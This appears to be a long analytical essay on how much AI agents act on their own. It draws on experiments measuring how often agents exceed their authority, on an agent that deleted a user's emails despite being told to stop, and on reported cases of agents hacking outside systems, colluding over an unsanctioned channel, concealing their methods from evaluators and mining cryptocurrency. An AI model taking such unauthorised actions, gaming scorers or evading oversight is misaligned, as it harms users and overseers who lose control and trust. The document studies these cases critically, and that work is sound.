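The team ran every task once in each of 24 configurations, which combined four models, low and high reasoning effort, and three frameworks. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, ranging from 10.5% in the best configuration to 26.6% in the worst. A Claude model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them without seeing its verdicts agreed with it on 97.

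The comparisons between configurations are more informative than the overall 19.2%, which doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use. The researchers built the tasks from known failures and deliberately left the unauthorised actions possible to see whether agents would take them. The tasks also had a five-minute limit. The judge looked only for the actions on each task's list, so agents may have overstepped in other ways that weren't counted.

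| What changed | Rates | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 15.4% to 23.7% | 8.3 |
| Framework | 18.1% to 19.7% | 1.6 |
| Reasoning effort | 19.3% (low), 19.1% (high) | 0.2 |
| Kind of pressure in the task | 17.6% (malicious), 23.5% (ordinary) | 5.9 |

The framework made far less difference here than in Qu and colleagues' tests. OpenHands almost never overstepped in those tests, but here it did about as badly as the other frameworks. The two studies varied different things when they changed the framework. Qu and colleagues compared whole products, including how readily each one goes ahead without asking. Zhang and colleagues gave every framework the same business tools and every agent a way to contact the user, which removed many of the differences a framework can make. The framework's effect still depended somewhat on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in about 14% of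 runs in OpenHands and in OpenAI's framework, but in 18.9% in Anthropic's.

The last row of the table comes from 87 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task contained text that an attacker had planted to make the agent overstep, and the other contained an ordinary pressure to overstep, such as the kind a vague instruction creates. Agents resisted the attacks better, perhaps because AI companies train models to recognise them. So a good deal of overstepping begins when an agent interprets a normal request too broadly.

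Agents that consulted the user before finishing the task exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This is the weakest of the comparisons, because the researchers didn't decide which agents would ask. Cautious agents may be more likely to ask questions and less likely to overstep. But the simulated user refused any unauthorised action that an agent proposed, so asking could itself have reduced overstepping. Removing the tool for contacting the user in a random half of the runs would show how much of the gap is due to asking.

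### The instruction that vanished from an inbox

Zhang and colleagues open with an invented user whose agent is supposed to suggest which emails to delete but deletes some itself. Something very similar had happened to Summer Yue in February. Yue is the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs and works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she had used an OpenClaw agent on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. She then pointed it at her real inbox and asked for suggestions, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails and continued despite her messages telling it to stop, so she had to run to her computer to end it.

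The likely cause is compaction, one of the two settings that improved the ARC-AGI-3 scores. Yue's real inbox was much bigger than the test one, so the framework had to summarise the conversation to fit it into the model's context. The summary apparently left out the instruction to wait for approval, so the model's prompt would then have included the task of cleaning up the inbox but not that condition.

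If so, the deletions are unusually hard to trace to a single source. Yue gave the right instruction. OpenClaw's developers chose to have the framework summarise long conversations. A model normally writes such summaries, so a model probably decided what to omit. The model then chose to delete emails, and the code did not require a person to approve that. Anyone who looked only at the instruction Yue typed would wrongly conclude that the agent knowingly disobeyed her.

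When Yue asked whether it remembered the instruction, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". This reply is weak evidence against the theory that the instruction was no longer in the context when the deletions began, because her question restated the instruction and language models readily agree with an accusation. The agent's weeks of good behaviour on the test inbox are better evidence, and they support the theory, though the real inbox differed in its contents as well as its size. Yue could test the theory by filling the test inbox with thousands of dull messages.

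An approval step for deletions would have protected the emails regardless of how the conversation was summarised. Putting the rule in one of the workspace files that OpenClaw adds to the prompt would also have been safer than putting it in a chat message, because the framework inserts those files again instead of relying on the summary.

### Why the shares add up to more than 100%

It is tempting to ask what percentage of an agent's behaviour comes from the model and what percentage from people. The formula from the MJ Rathbun case, $1 - p_D/p_F$, gives the share of incidents that would disappear after a change. In Qu and colleagues' results, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code. Moving it to OpenHands would have reduced that to 1.1%, so the framework accounts for

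$$1 - \frac{1.1}{27.7} \approx 96\%$$

of the incidents. Keeping Claude Code and replacing Sonnet with MiniMax would have reduced the rate to 11.8%, so the model accounts for

$$1 - \frac{11.8}{27.7} \approx 57\%.$$

The two shares add up to 153% because many of the incidents needed both this model and this framework. Changing either would have prevented them, so they count towards both shares. Reporting only one of the two figures can make the same deletions look almost entirely due to the framework or mostly due to the model.

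The experiments are most useful for estimating roughly how much a particular change, such as adding a paragraph about consent or switching to a different framework or model, would reduce overstepping in conditions like those tested. They are much less informative about behaviour that every configuration shares. In Zhang and colleagues' study, even the best configuration exceeded its authority in 10.5% of runs. Comparing the 24 configurations can't show whether this remaining overstepping comes from training methods that all the companies use, the wording of the tasks, or how tempting the researchers made them.

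Swapping models also changes everything about the model at once, including its size, training data and training rewards. The result can show that a habit comes from the model, but not which part of training produced it.

An average also can't establish what happened in a single case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reruns of Yue's task showed agents deleting emails in 40% of runs with a summarised conversation and in 1% without one. The lost instruction would then be by far the most likely explanation, but someone would still have to read the log to know whether the summary had dropped it that day.

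## The argument that an agent is only a program in a loop

Tracing an action to "the model's choice" assumes that a model can choose. Some critics reject this way of talking because they see an agent as software that people wrote, and they think calling it autonomous or "rogue" hides the people responsible. The dispute intensified after an incident at OpenAI in mid-2026. Large numbers of agents that the company was training and testing coordinated with one another and reached outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to do either.

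### The sceptics' case

In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport responded to the incident in late August. He describes an agent as a fairly simple program that asks a language model to suggest the next action, carries it out and repeats. Because the prompt grows with every round, the program may pass part of the job to a second loop with a shorter prompt. Newport therefore thinks "prompt management strategy" is a better name than "agent swarm".

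He also warns against reading the models' reasoning transcripts as evidence of a plot. OpenAI had published extracts, including one in which the model identified the activity as hacking and wrote, "We should not." Newport points to studies in which models gave plausible reasons that had little to do with how they reached their answers. Models have also learned from many stories about AI turning on its makers, and are more likely to imitate those stories when a prompt mentions that the model is an AI system. He thinks the transcripts are probably after-the-fact rationalisations written in a familiar style.

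In *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) objects mainly to the word "rogue", which he argues implies independently deciding to do something prohibited. He was writing about later reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed Australian and US government databases when they couldn't finish their research tasks. As far as he could tell, OpenAI hadn't forbidden this, so he concluded that the agents had broken no rule and that calling them rogue only gave the company an excuse.

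Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, call language models "plot extenders". They argue that a model can only continue the story that earlier text began, while a person whose plan keeps failing can step back and ask whether the plan was foolish. When an agent does something destructive while pursuing a harmless request, they attribute it to a limit in the agent's general intelligence rather than to rebellion.

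*Critique of Agent Model* (Xing, Deng and Hou, 2026) presents a more technical version of this doubt. It calls a system "agentic" if its competence lies in workflows that engineers built around the model, and "agentive" if its capabilities arise within the system. An agentive system would have its own structures for goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. In a passage that Stephen Downes quotes on his website, the paper describes an agent that keeps updating its own parameters as it gains experience. An OpenClaw agent falls well short of this because its identity comes from a text file, a timer starts it, and the notes it writes don't change the model's parameters. But Xing and colleagues think machines could have real autonomy, and they propose a design for achieving it.

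### Does human code mean human decisions?

In its simplest form, the sceptical argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. An agent is a program, written by people, that repeatedly asks a model for an action and carries it out.
2. A program can do only what people have built into it.
3. Therefore, people decide whatever an agent does.

None of these writers states the argument quite so bluntly. Newport would probably reject its conclusion, since he cites the messages that unrelated loops left for each other as an example of "truly original" behaviour. The reader who compared MJ Rathbun to a typewriter came closer to accepting it.

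The first premise is true, but we can infer little from it about what an agent will do. A computer's processor also runs a short, fixed loop, in which it fetches an instruction, executes it and moves on to the next. The loop is the same whether the computer is calculating wages or simulating a flight, so nobody could tell which from the loop alone. An agent's loop likewise doesn't determine which steps the agent will take. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) includes this in its definition of agency as persistent, goal-directed computation that generates its courses of action as it goes.

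Newport's word "suggestion" also makes the model's part sound smaller than it is, because people can turn a suggestion down. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, a review of philosophical work on AI agents, quote a distinction between technical and decisional autonomy. A system can be technically autonomous, working without human help, and still only advise the person who decides. That describes an agent whose operator reviews every command. If the framework automatically executes any command in the right format, the model's output is no longer advice, because it determines what happens next.

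The second premise is older than language models. In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote of the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, that "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied that machines often took him by surprise, usually because he hadn't fully worked out what to expect. He thought the objection rested on the mistaken assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. For example, a programmer can write every line of a program without knowing what it will do.

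Elsewhere in the paper, Turing describes a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict its outputs for untried numbers from the outputs they had already seen. Turing could presumably have worked out any output by following his own instructions, but the developers of a modern language model can't do that in practice. They wrote the training procedure, which set billions of parameters whose combined effect they can only partly explain. Turing expected something like this of machines that learn, writing that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

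Turing also considered how a machine can learn if fixed rules describe everything it does, a puzzle that closely resembles the argument about loops. He answered that learning changes only rules of a lesser kind, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. An agent's loop is like a constitution, and its plans and notes are more like ordinary laws. Someone can't learn the agent's plans by reading only the loop's code, just as they can't learn the speed limit by reading only the constitution.

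In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) argue that the second premise is out of date, using the game-playing program AlphaZero as their example. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and its developers found that it played better as they removed human input. The example shows that a program can find its own means to an end, since AlphaZero made moves that nobody had taught it. It doesn't show that a program can choose its own ends, because people chose the games and made winning the aim.

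People built and trained everything that produced those moves, even if they foresaw none of them. A defender of the premise could point this out, but it doesn't support the conclusion. Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work wasn't just "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". Teachers influence their pupils' decisions without making those decisions for them. An AI company has far more control over a model than any teacher has over a pupil, which is a good reason to hold the company responsible, but it doesn't mean that someone at the company picked the action.

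### Unpredictability and self-government

Turing's reply doesn't establish that an agent governs itself, because dice are unpredictable too. The standard measure of unpredictability is entropy, in bits:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$. A throw of a fair die has an entropy of about 2.58 bits. A step in which an agent takes one action with 99% probability and another with 1% has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits, and a hundred independent steps like it have about as much as three throws of the die. If unpredictability were autonomy, the die would be far more autonomous than the agent, and an operator could make an agent more autonomous by raising the temperature setting until it wrote nonsense.

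Turing suggested that intelligent behaviour departs slightly from the completely disciplined behaviour of ordinary computation, without becoming random or falling into "pointless repetitive loops". Auto-GPT often got stuck in such loops.

Unlike the die, a goal-directed system responds to how things are going. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) traces this idea to Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, who explained goal-directedness as feedback. The system detects a gap between the present state and a target, then acts to reduce it. A thermostat does this and is very predictable. An agent that finds another route when the first is blocked is also goal-directed, though its operator may not be able to guess the route. So how predictable a system is doesn't settle whether it is pursuing a goal.

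### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. With the physical stance, we use its circuits and the laws of physics. With the design stance, we rely on what its makers built it to do. With the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and goals and expect it to act sensibly on them. An opponent who expects the computer to protect its queen is taking the intentional stance, and will usually do better than one who tries to calculate the currents in its circuits. *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, explains that we adopt this stance because it works, and that Dennett sometimes extended it even to thermostats.

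In *True Believers*, Dennett compares two views of belief. On the first, whether a person has a particular belief is an internal fact that observers can only guess at, like whether the person has a particular virus. On the second, it depends on interpretation, like whether the person has style or talent. Dennett draws on both views, holding that beliefs are objective but that an observer can find them only by using the intentional stance.

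Dennett's example of the super-physicists, reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, challenges the argument that an agent has no goals because it is only a program. The super-physicists can predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones by tracking particles, without treating anyone on Wall Street as wanting or believing anything. If a complete mechanical description ruled out goals, the brokers wouldn't have any either. Dennett thought the super-physicists would be missing a real pattern. A broker can place the same order in many physically different ways, and what these have in common is that they are all orders to buy. An agent can likewise pursue one result through many different commands, and the code of its loop doesn't show what those commands have in common.

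The stance has well-known weaknesses. In *Collected Papers, Volume 1*, Stich considered much of Dennett's account close to the truth but criticised its instrumentalism (treating beliefs as devices for prediction) and its "infatuation with idealized rationality". The second criticism is especially relevant to language models, which can solve a hard problem and then do something foolish, so an observer who always expects them to act sensibly will often be wrong.

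*Is the ‘Agent’ Paradigm a Limiting Framework* (2025) adds that describing models as agents can be useful but can also obscure how they work. In the case of Summer Yue's inbox, for example, someone taking the design stance would check whether the summary of the conversation left out her instruction, but someone who concludes that the agent defied her has no reason to.

### Agents with goals that other people gave them

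Computer scientists were already arguing in the 1990s about what distinguishes an agent from a program. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time. The system must pursue its own agenda, and its actions must affect what it senses later. A payroll program isn't an agent, because its output doesn't normally affect its later input and it stops after each run. Franklin and Graesser accept that a thermostat is an agent under their definition.

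They say an agent's "own agenda" can be made up of goals that someone else designed in. They also state that all software agents are programs, though not all programs are agents. So by their definition, an agent can be autonomous even if it is a program and people gave it its goals.

However, the definition is too broad to settle the dispute. The thirteen-line token bot qualifies, since it reads a feed, posts to it and later reads the replies. But a workflow that launches a token every day at noon could also qualify if news of its last token appeared in the feed. Franklin and Graesser also list a property that only some agents have, "flexible", which means that a system's actions are not scripted. The bot is more flexible than the workflow.

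Other accounts set a standard that a thermostat doesn't meet, but they don't require an agent to invent its own goals. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A thermostat doesn't represent how heating affects a room, because its designers built that knowledge into the device.

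Chai and Railton instead list seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room has several of them in a modest form, while a speck of dust that followed the same path would have none. They observe that people still set most of the goals of current AI agents, which are free mainly to form sub-goals and carry out plans. They regard this as limited but real agency.

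### Goals from an agent's own motivations

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, set a much stricter standard for autonomy, but a very loose one for agency. They count anything that serves a purpose as an agent, so a cup is an agent while it holds someone's coffee. An autonomous agent must generate its own goals from motivations. For example, greed might produce the goal of robbing a bank. They class ordinary programs as agents and the programmers who write them as autonomous agents.

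Their example of an autonomous machine is a robot with three motivations, which they call achievement, hunger and self-preservation. Its usual goal is to fit tyres to cars. Without anyone telling it to at the time, it replaces that goal with recharging when its power runs low, and decides to pause when it is about to overheat.

In a later paper, *Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno call this the strong view and contrast it with a weak view, in which autonomy means independence from others and comes in degrees. They cite Franklin and Graesser's phrase "its own agenda" in support of the strong view, but overlook that Franklin and Graesser explicitly included goals designed by others. In a longer paper with the same main title, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe connect the strong view to the Greek roots of "autonomy", which mean self-law or self-government. Under the strong view, an agent either generates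 its own goals or doesn't, while researchers who take the weak view can adjust an agent's independence to suit the job.

The difficulty is where the motivations come from. The robot's "achievement" is fitting tyres, which is what the factory wanted. If motivations can come from someone else, an operator could apparently make an agent autonomous by writing "you love money" in its personality file and letting it decide what to do. The line "Don't stand down" in MJ Rathbun's file worked in much this way. The agent may have derived the goal of shaming a maintainer from it, although the line didn't describe a result to achieve.

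If an agent had to create its own motivations to be autonomous, people wouldn't be autonomous either, since nobody chooses to feel hungry. Luck and d'Inverno avoid this problem by treating motivations as basic and internal to the agent. A line in a text file isn't internal in that sense, but a tendency the model learned in training might be.

Xing and colleagues' distinction between agentic and agentive systems also depends on what is inside the system, which is a poor guide to who made a decision. If an operator removes a sentence from the personality file and fine-tunes the model to behave as though the sentence were still there, the tendency is now inside the model, but the operator is just as responsible for it as before. Ayrey had already put much of Truth Terminal's personality into the model this way, partly by accident.

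Whether a behaviour comes from a file or from training does affect how easily people can change it. Anyone with access can delete a line from a file in seconds, but removing a trained behaviour takes more training and may not fully work. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that attaching a predictive model to a separate, engineered program makes the system easier to govern but creates a bottleneck between the two. An agentive system would be harder for its operator to correct, which is a practical reason to keep the distinction.

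*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) suggests that even training on fixed data may not be enough. It requires objectives and lasting internal states that the surrounding software doesn't wholly construct. A bacterium would meet this requirement, and the paper proposes that machines may have to learn by interacting with the physical world to meet it. Archer and Suhendra doubt that this would work, because a model with a body could still interpret every setback as part of the same plot. The strict accounts therefore disagree about what current agents are missing.

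Archer and Suhendra's own criterion, the ability to question a plan, needs a clearer test. If it refers to behaviour, agents sometimes show at least the beginnings of it. Judging by the rates in Zhang and colleagues' study of unauthorised actions, agents consulted the user before finishing in just under a third of runs. But asking could be a trained habit, and checking one detail is much less than rethinking a plan. A better test would be to give agents a task that new facts make pointless partway through, and count how many stop. If the criterion refers to an experience of absurdity, though, neither this test nor the OpenAI incident can show whether a model has it.

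### OpenAI's agents

On 1 September Newport added a correction to his article, which had given the impression that OpenAI launched a few loops that each created its own swarm. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had studied the incident at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. Citing their report, Newport wrote that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent loops that did little or no delegating. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that about 1,200 agents coordinated and 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Each agent was still a program in a loop, but "prompt management" doesn't explain why they worked together, because METR describes the channel they used as unsanctioned.

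Newport also compared a long run to a game of telephone, in which the original goal gradually becomes garbled. If that were the whole explanation, the agents' discussions should have wandered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the hardest 22%. A task in that group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task:

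$$\frac{0.93/0.22}{0.07/0.78} \approx 47$$

Fortune took the pattern as a sign of high motivation. A less dramatic explanation is that agents with easier tasks finished before they needed help. Unlike random garbling, both explanations connect the discussions to the tasks. Fortune also described the behaviour as an extended form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score in ways its developers didn't intend.

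One of Newport's readers defended the intentional stance by predicting that the agents wouldn't have done many of the things they did if they hadn't "believed" that the scorer would check how they got their answers. OpenAI could test this by making clear in some runs that only the answer counts. If attempts at concealment largely disappeared in those runs, describing the agents in terms of beliefs and goals would be justified, whatever the transcripts contained. If the attempts continued at the same rate, a trained habit would be the more likely explanation.

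The accounts of agency give different verdicts on the incident.

| Account | Requirement | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Franklin and Graesser | Sensing and acting over time, with an agenda that others may have designed | Meet it |
| Dennett | Goals that help observers predict behaviour | Meet it if predictions like the reader's succeed |
| Luck and d'Inverno | Goals generated from the agent's own motivations | Unproven, since the known goals served tasks that OpenAI had set |
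| Xing and colleagues | Goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning within the system | Fall short, since OpenAI set the tasks and ran the training |

Readers of Newport's article also disagreed about whether the cooperation was new. One called it emergent, meaning that it had arisen without anyone training the models to do it. Another thought the agents had applied a trained skill in a new place, and quoted OpenAI's description of the model with the broadest confirmed role, which the company had trained "to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration". The first reader's side replied that handing work to sub-agents is different from what happened here, where hundreds of agents with separate tasks organised themselves without a manager. In his correction, Newport came closer to the second reader's view, accepting that the model's tuning might have made the communication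 "somewhat expected".

Training probably explains much of the agents' tendency to cooperate, but that doesn't mean anyone chose what they would cooperate on. OpenAI could measure the effect of collaboration training by giving the same tasks to two versions of the model, one with that training and one without. If the version without it cooperated almost as often, the training couldn't be the main cause. Agents might also copy each other once a few had started cooperating, so OpenAI would need to run many separate groups instead of counting every agent in one group as independent evidence.

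The sceptics' argument is strongest on responsibility. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to the agents and decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. People therefore had a chance to intervene before the attack in July, and describing the agents as rogue could distract from that.

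But Higgins also writes that AI cannot take independent actions, which the alert doesn't support. The staff let the agents continue but didn't choose what they did next. His point about missing prohibitions also fits this incident less well than the later ones. According to OpenAI's report, as quoted by Newport's readers, the company had blocked its agents' internet access. Higgins thinks OpenAI could easily have solved the problem by telling its agents not to hack, but an instruction in a prompt only makes an action less likely.

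Newport argues that a company that gives powerful tools to a system it can't predict, and leaves it unsupervised, is at fault for the damage. His argument doesn't depend on people having chosen the agents' actions. Similarly, the owner of a dangerous dog can be liable for a bite without having decided whom the dog would bite.

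## Where the cases place the boundary

The same system can follow a script at one point and do something nobody planned at another, so the boundary has to separate actions, not systems. The table applies the six questions of the decision trace to one action from each of the five systems. The MJ Rathbun column assumes that the operator told the truth, and the ROME column follows the developers' account.

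| Question | Truth Terminal endorses GOAT | Two bots launch Luminous | A Moltbook agent posts on its heartbeat | MJ Rathbun attacks Shambaugh | ROME mines cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what started the run? | Human at the time | Human at the time | Code | Code, probably | Code |
| Who set the goal? | Training, human at the time | Human at the time | Prompt | Prompt, model's choice | Prompt for the task; training or model's choice for the mining |
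| Who chose the steps? | Code, prompt, model's choice | Human at the time, code | Prompt, model's choice | Model's choice, prompt | Model's choice, training |
| Who wrote the content? | Model's choice, training | Model's choice, prompt, training | Model's choice, prompt, training | Model's choice, prompt, training | Model's choice, training |
| Who approved it? | Human at the time | Code, model's choice | Usually no person | No person | No person |
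| Who could have stopped it? | Ayrey or the model | The developers or Aether's model | The operator, Moltbook or the model | The operator or the model | The team or the model |

In every case, a model that people had trained wrote the words or commands. People also gave it whatever the action required, such as an X account, a GitHub login or a server full of processors. In four of the cases, someone supplied at least a broad goal. In the ROME case, nobody is known to have supplied the goal of mining, which is why it attracted so much attention.

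The cases differ more in the other rows. A person started Truth Terminal's endorsement and the Luminous launch, while timers or other software started the rest. naaate gave explicit instructions for launching Luminous, but MJ Rathbun's model worked out its own steps, from researching Shambaugh to publishing the post. Truth Terminal's was the only case in which a person read the text before publication.

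The cases don't rank in the same order in each of these rows. Truth Terminal had the closest supervision, yet its favourite subject came from a training accident. The bots in the Luminous launch did almost exactly what naaate had asked, though nobody supervised them. So Luminous looks more autonomous if the measure is supervision, and Truth Terminal does if the measure is where the idea came from.

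The PARADOX series that followed Luminous involved the same two bots, but it would need its own column because the answers in the first two rows would be different.

### Three published ways to draw the line

In December 2024, Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguished workflows from agents by what controls the sequence of steps. Models and tools in a workflow follow "predefined code paths", while the model in an agent directs its own process and decides which tools to use. One example of a workflow writes marketing copy and then translates it. Another sorts customers' questions and sends each kind to its own prompt. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take.

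The distinction is clear for a single step but can be unclear for a whole system. Anthropic classes its "orchestrator-workers" pattern as a workflow, but many programmers would call it an agent. In this pattern, a central model divides a task into parts and delegates them to other models. Code fixes the overall sequence of dividing, delegating and combining, while the model decides what the parts are.

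*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. It grades autonomy by what the user still does rather than by the agent's code.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and makes the decisions; the agent helps on request |
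| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords, removes obstacles and signs off on consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can only switch the agent off |

(The "operator" at Level 1 is a user who does most of the work, which is almost the opposite of the hands-off operators in the cases above.)

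On this view, developers can set an agent's level of autonomy separately from its ability. An agent that can use only a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision, while a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult someone before each action. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, so the user can be another AI. According to the 2026 survey, *Defining AI Agents* covers this scale alongside others that grade an agent's task performance or role.

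Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates limiting an agent's level of autonomy. A change to the agent's model, prompts or tools could invalidate its certificate. OpenClaw agents would be hard to certify because an agent that rewrites its personality file changes its own prompt.

Feng and colleagues' method for finding an agent's level has a weakness, because the result depends on the model's ability, which they want to keep separate from autonomy. A tester first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks, then allows more and more help until it reaches a chosen success rate. An agent that reaches the rate alone gets Level 5. A weak model that fails alone will therefore get a lower level than a strong model in the same framework.

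*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes three dimensions of agency based on how the system behaves. Preference rigidity is how consistently it keeps the same preferences and decision-making habits across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of repeatedly asking for clarification. Goal persistence is how steadily it pursues a goal when its first approach fails.

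They want to measure and adjust all three inside the model. While a model processes text, each of its layers $\ell$ produces a long list of numbers, $h_\ell$. Researchers would train a probe, which is a simple classifier, to find a direction $v_{d,\ell}$ in those numbers that corresponds to dimension $d$. Software would then push the numbers along that direction:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha_d v_{d,\ell}$$

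The software would keep adjusting the strength of the push, $\alpha_d$, until a second probe gave the desired reading on a scale from −1 to 1. Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that this still needs testing. Even if it works, it can't change a timer or an approval step, because those are outside the model. An operator who rents a closed model over the internet has no access to its internal numbers, so the AI company would have to make the adjustments.

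The next table applies the three approaches to the same three cases. The last three rows are rough because they rely on public behaviour instead of probes.

| | Truth Terminal's endorsement | Luminous launch | MJ Rathbun's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow or agent | Agent with very few tools | Mostly a workflow | Agent |
| Level | 4 if Ayrey only approved finished posts, lower if he steered the drafts | Close to 5 | Between 4 and 5 |
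| Preference rigidity | High | Little evidence | Mixed, since it apologised and then complained again |
| Independent operation | Low for posts | High | High |
| Goal persistence | Little evidence | Untested, since nothing got in the way | High |

The two classifications differ most on Luminous. By Anthropic's distinction, it was close to scripted software, because naaate and Clanker's code had fixed most of the steps. By the five levels, it was near the top, because neither bot consulted naaate after the request. It misses Level 5 only because the developers had the off switch and naaate didn't. The reverse is true of Truth Terminal, which counts as an agent under Anthropic's distinction because its model chose when to use the posting command, but has a lower level because of Ayrey's approval. Anthropic's distinction doesn't account for a person who picks among a model's drafts.

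MJ Rathbun rates high for autonomy on nearly every measure. Its design was Level 4, because its operator could still send it messages, which Level 5 doesn't allow. But the operator mostly used those messages to tell it not to ask, so in practice it was close to Level 5.

None of the three approaches accounts for where a goal came from. Even goal persistence does not, because an agent can pursue someone else's goal very persistently.

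### How much autonomy people give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the best published figures. It draws on data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and on 998,481 tool calls that customers' own software made through Anthropic's models. The study defines an agent as any AI system with tools for taking actions. This is looser than the definition in the 2024 post, so the data can include workflows.

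Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic suggests that users had come to trust the tool more and were giving it more ambitious tasks.

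Experienced users supervise differently from beginners. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving each step and start watching for trouble. That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that these users may be attempting harder tasks, which need more correction.

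In the customers' data, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. A Claude model made these judgments by reading each call. The true level of involvement could be lower than 73%, because the model sometimes identified a person where there was none, or higher, because customers may review actions in ways that Anthropic can't see. All of this describes one company's models up to early 2026, and agents have improved a lot since.

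*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of companies. It documents 30 prominent products, of which 12 are chat applications, 5 are browser agents and 13 are systems for automating business tasks. The index's website puts the chat agents at Levels 1 to 3 on Feng and colleagues' scale and the browser agents at Levels 4 to 5. The business agents are at Levels 1 to 2 while a customer is designing them and at Levels 3 to 5 once they are running.

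Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and demonstrations rather than experiments, so the levels describe how companies present their products more than how people use them. Some chat agents were also rated Level 1, even though the entry rules required at least Level 2. Level 1 presumably describes the most hands-on way to use those agents.

The business agents can have a high level of autonomy even when people make many of the decisions. A customer lays out the process in detail, and the level rises when the customer stops watching. Clanker's template worked in much the same way.

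*Defining AI Agents* states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which seems to contradict the Level 5 ratings. The disagreement is probably over what "fully autonomous" means. A product can reach Level 5 because its user can intervene only by stopping it, and many people would expect the term to mean more than that.

### Long runs and borrowed goals

An agent that fixes bugs for 45 minutes without input from its user is still pursuing the user's goal. The length of the run is a sign of operational autonomy, but it doesn't show who chose the goal.

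The length of a turn isn't a very pure measure of operational autonomy either. Anthropic mentions a setting that makes one of its models produce text 2.5 times faster. If a 45-minute run consisted entirely of producing text, it would take 18 minutes at that speed, with the same decisions. A turn also ends when the model asks the user a question, even though the model decided to ask.

Anthropic had Claude score the autonomy of tool calls from 1 to 10, where a low score means that the agent appears to be following explicit human instructions. These scores have the same limitation. Routine system checks on a heartbeat averaged 8.0, slightly more than trading cryptocurrency for profit, at 7.7. But someone normally sets up a heartbeat and writes down what to check, so a high score can mean that the person gave the instructions earlier.

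MJ Rathbun came closest to goal autonomy when it planned to build a case for AI contributors' rights. The plan took up a few lines at the end of a log, so measuring run length would not reveal it.

### A test for a single action

It is more useful to ask whether the action would still have happened without the human message that asked for it, with a different prompt, or with a different model. As in the controlled experiments, only one of these should change at a time while everything else stays the same, and the answer is how much the frequency of the action changes.

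If the agent doesn't take the action without the message, the decision was mostly the sender's. If it still takes the action without the message but stops under a different prompt, the prompt's writer had a large part in the decision. If only changing the model stops the action, training is the most likely source.

The action needs a precise description because the answers for launching Luminous differ from those for naming it. The entries below are estimates because nobody has done the runs.

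| Would it have happened ... | Launching the token | Choosing the name Luminous | Publishing the attack on Shambaugh |
|---|---|---|---|
| without a human message asking for it? | Almost certainly not that evening | No, since there would have been nothing to name | Probably, if the operator told the truth |
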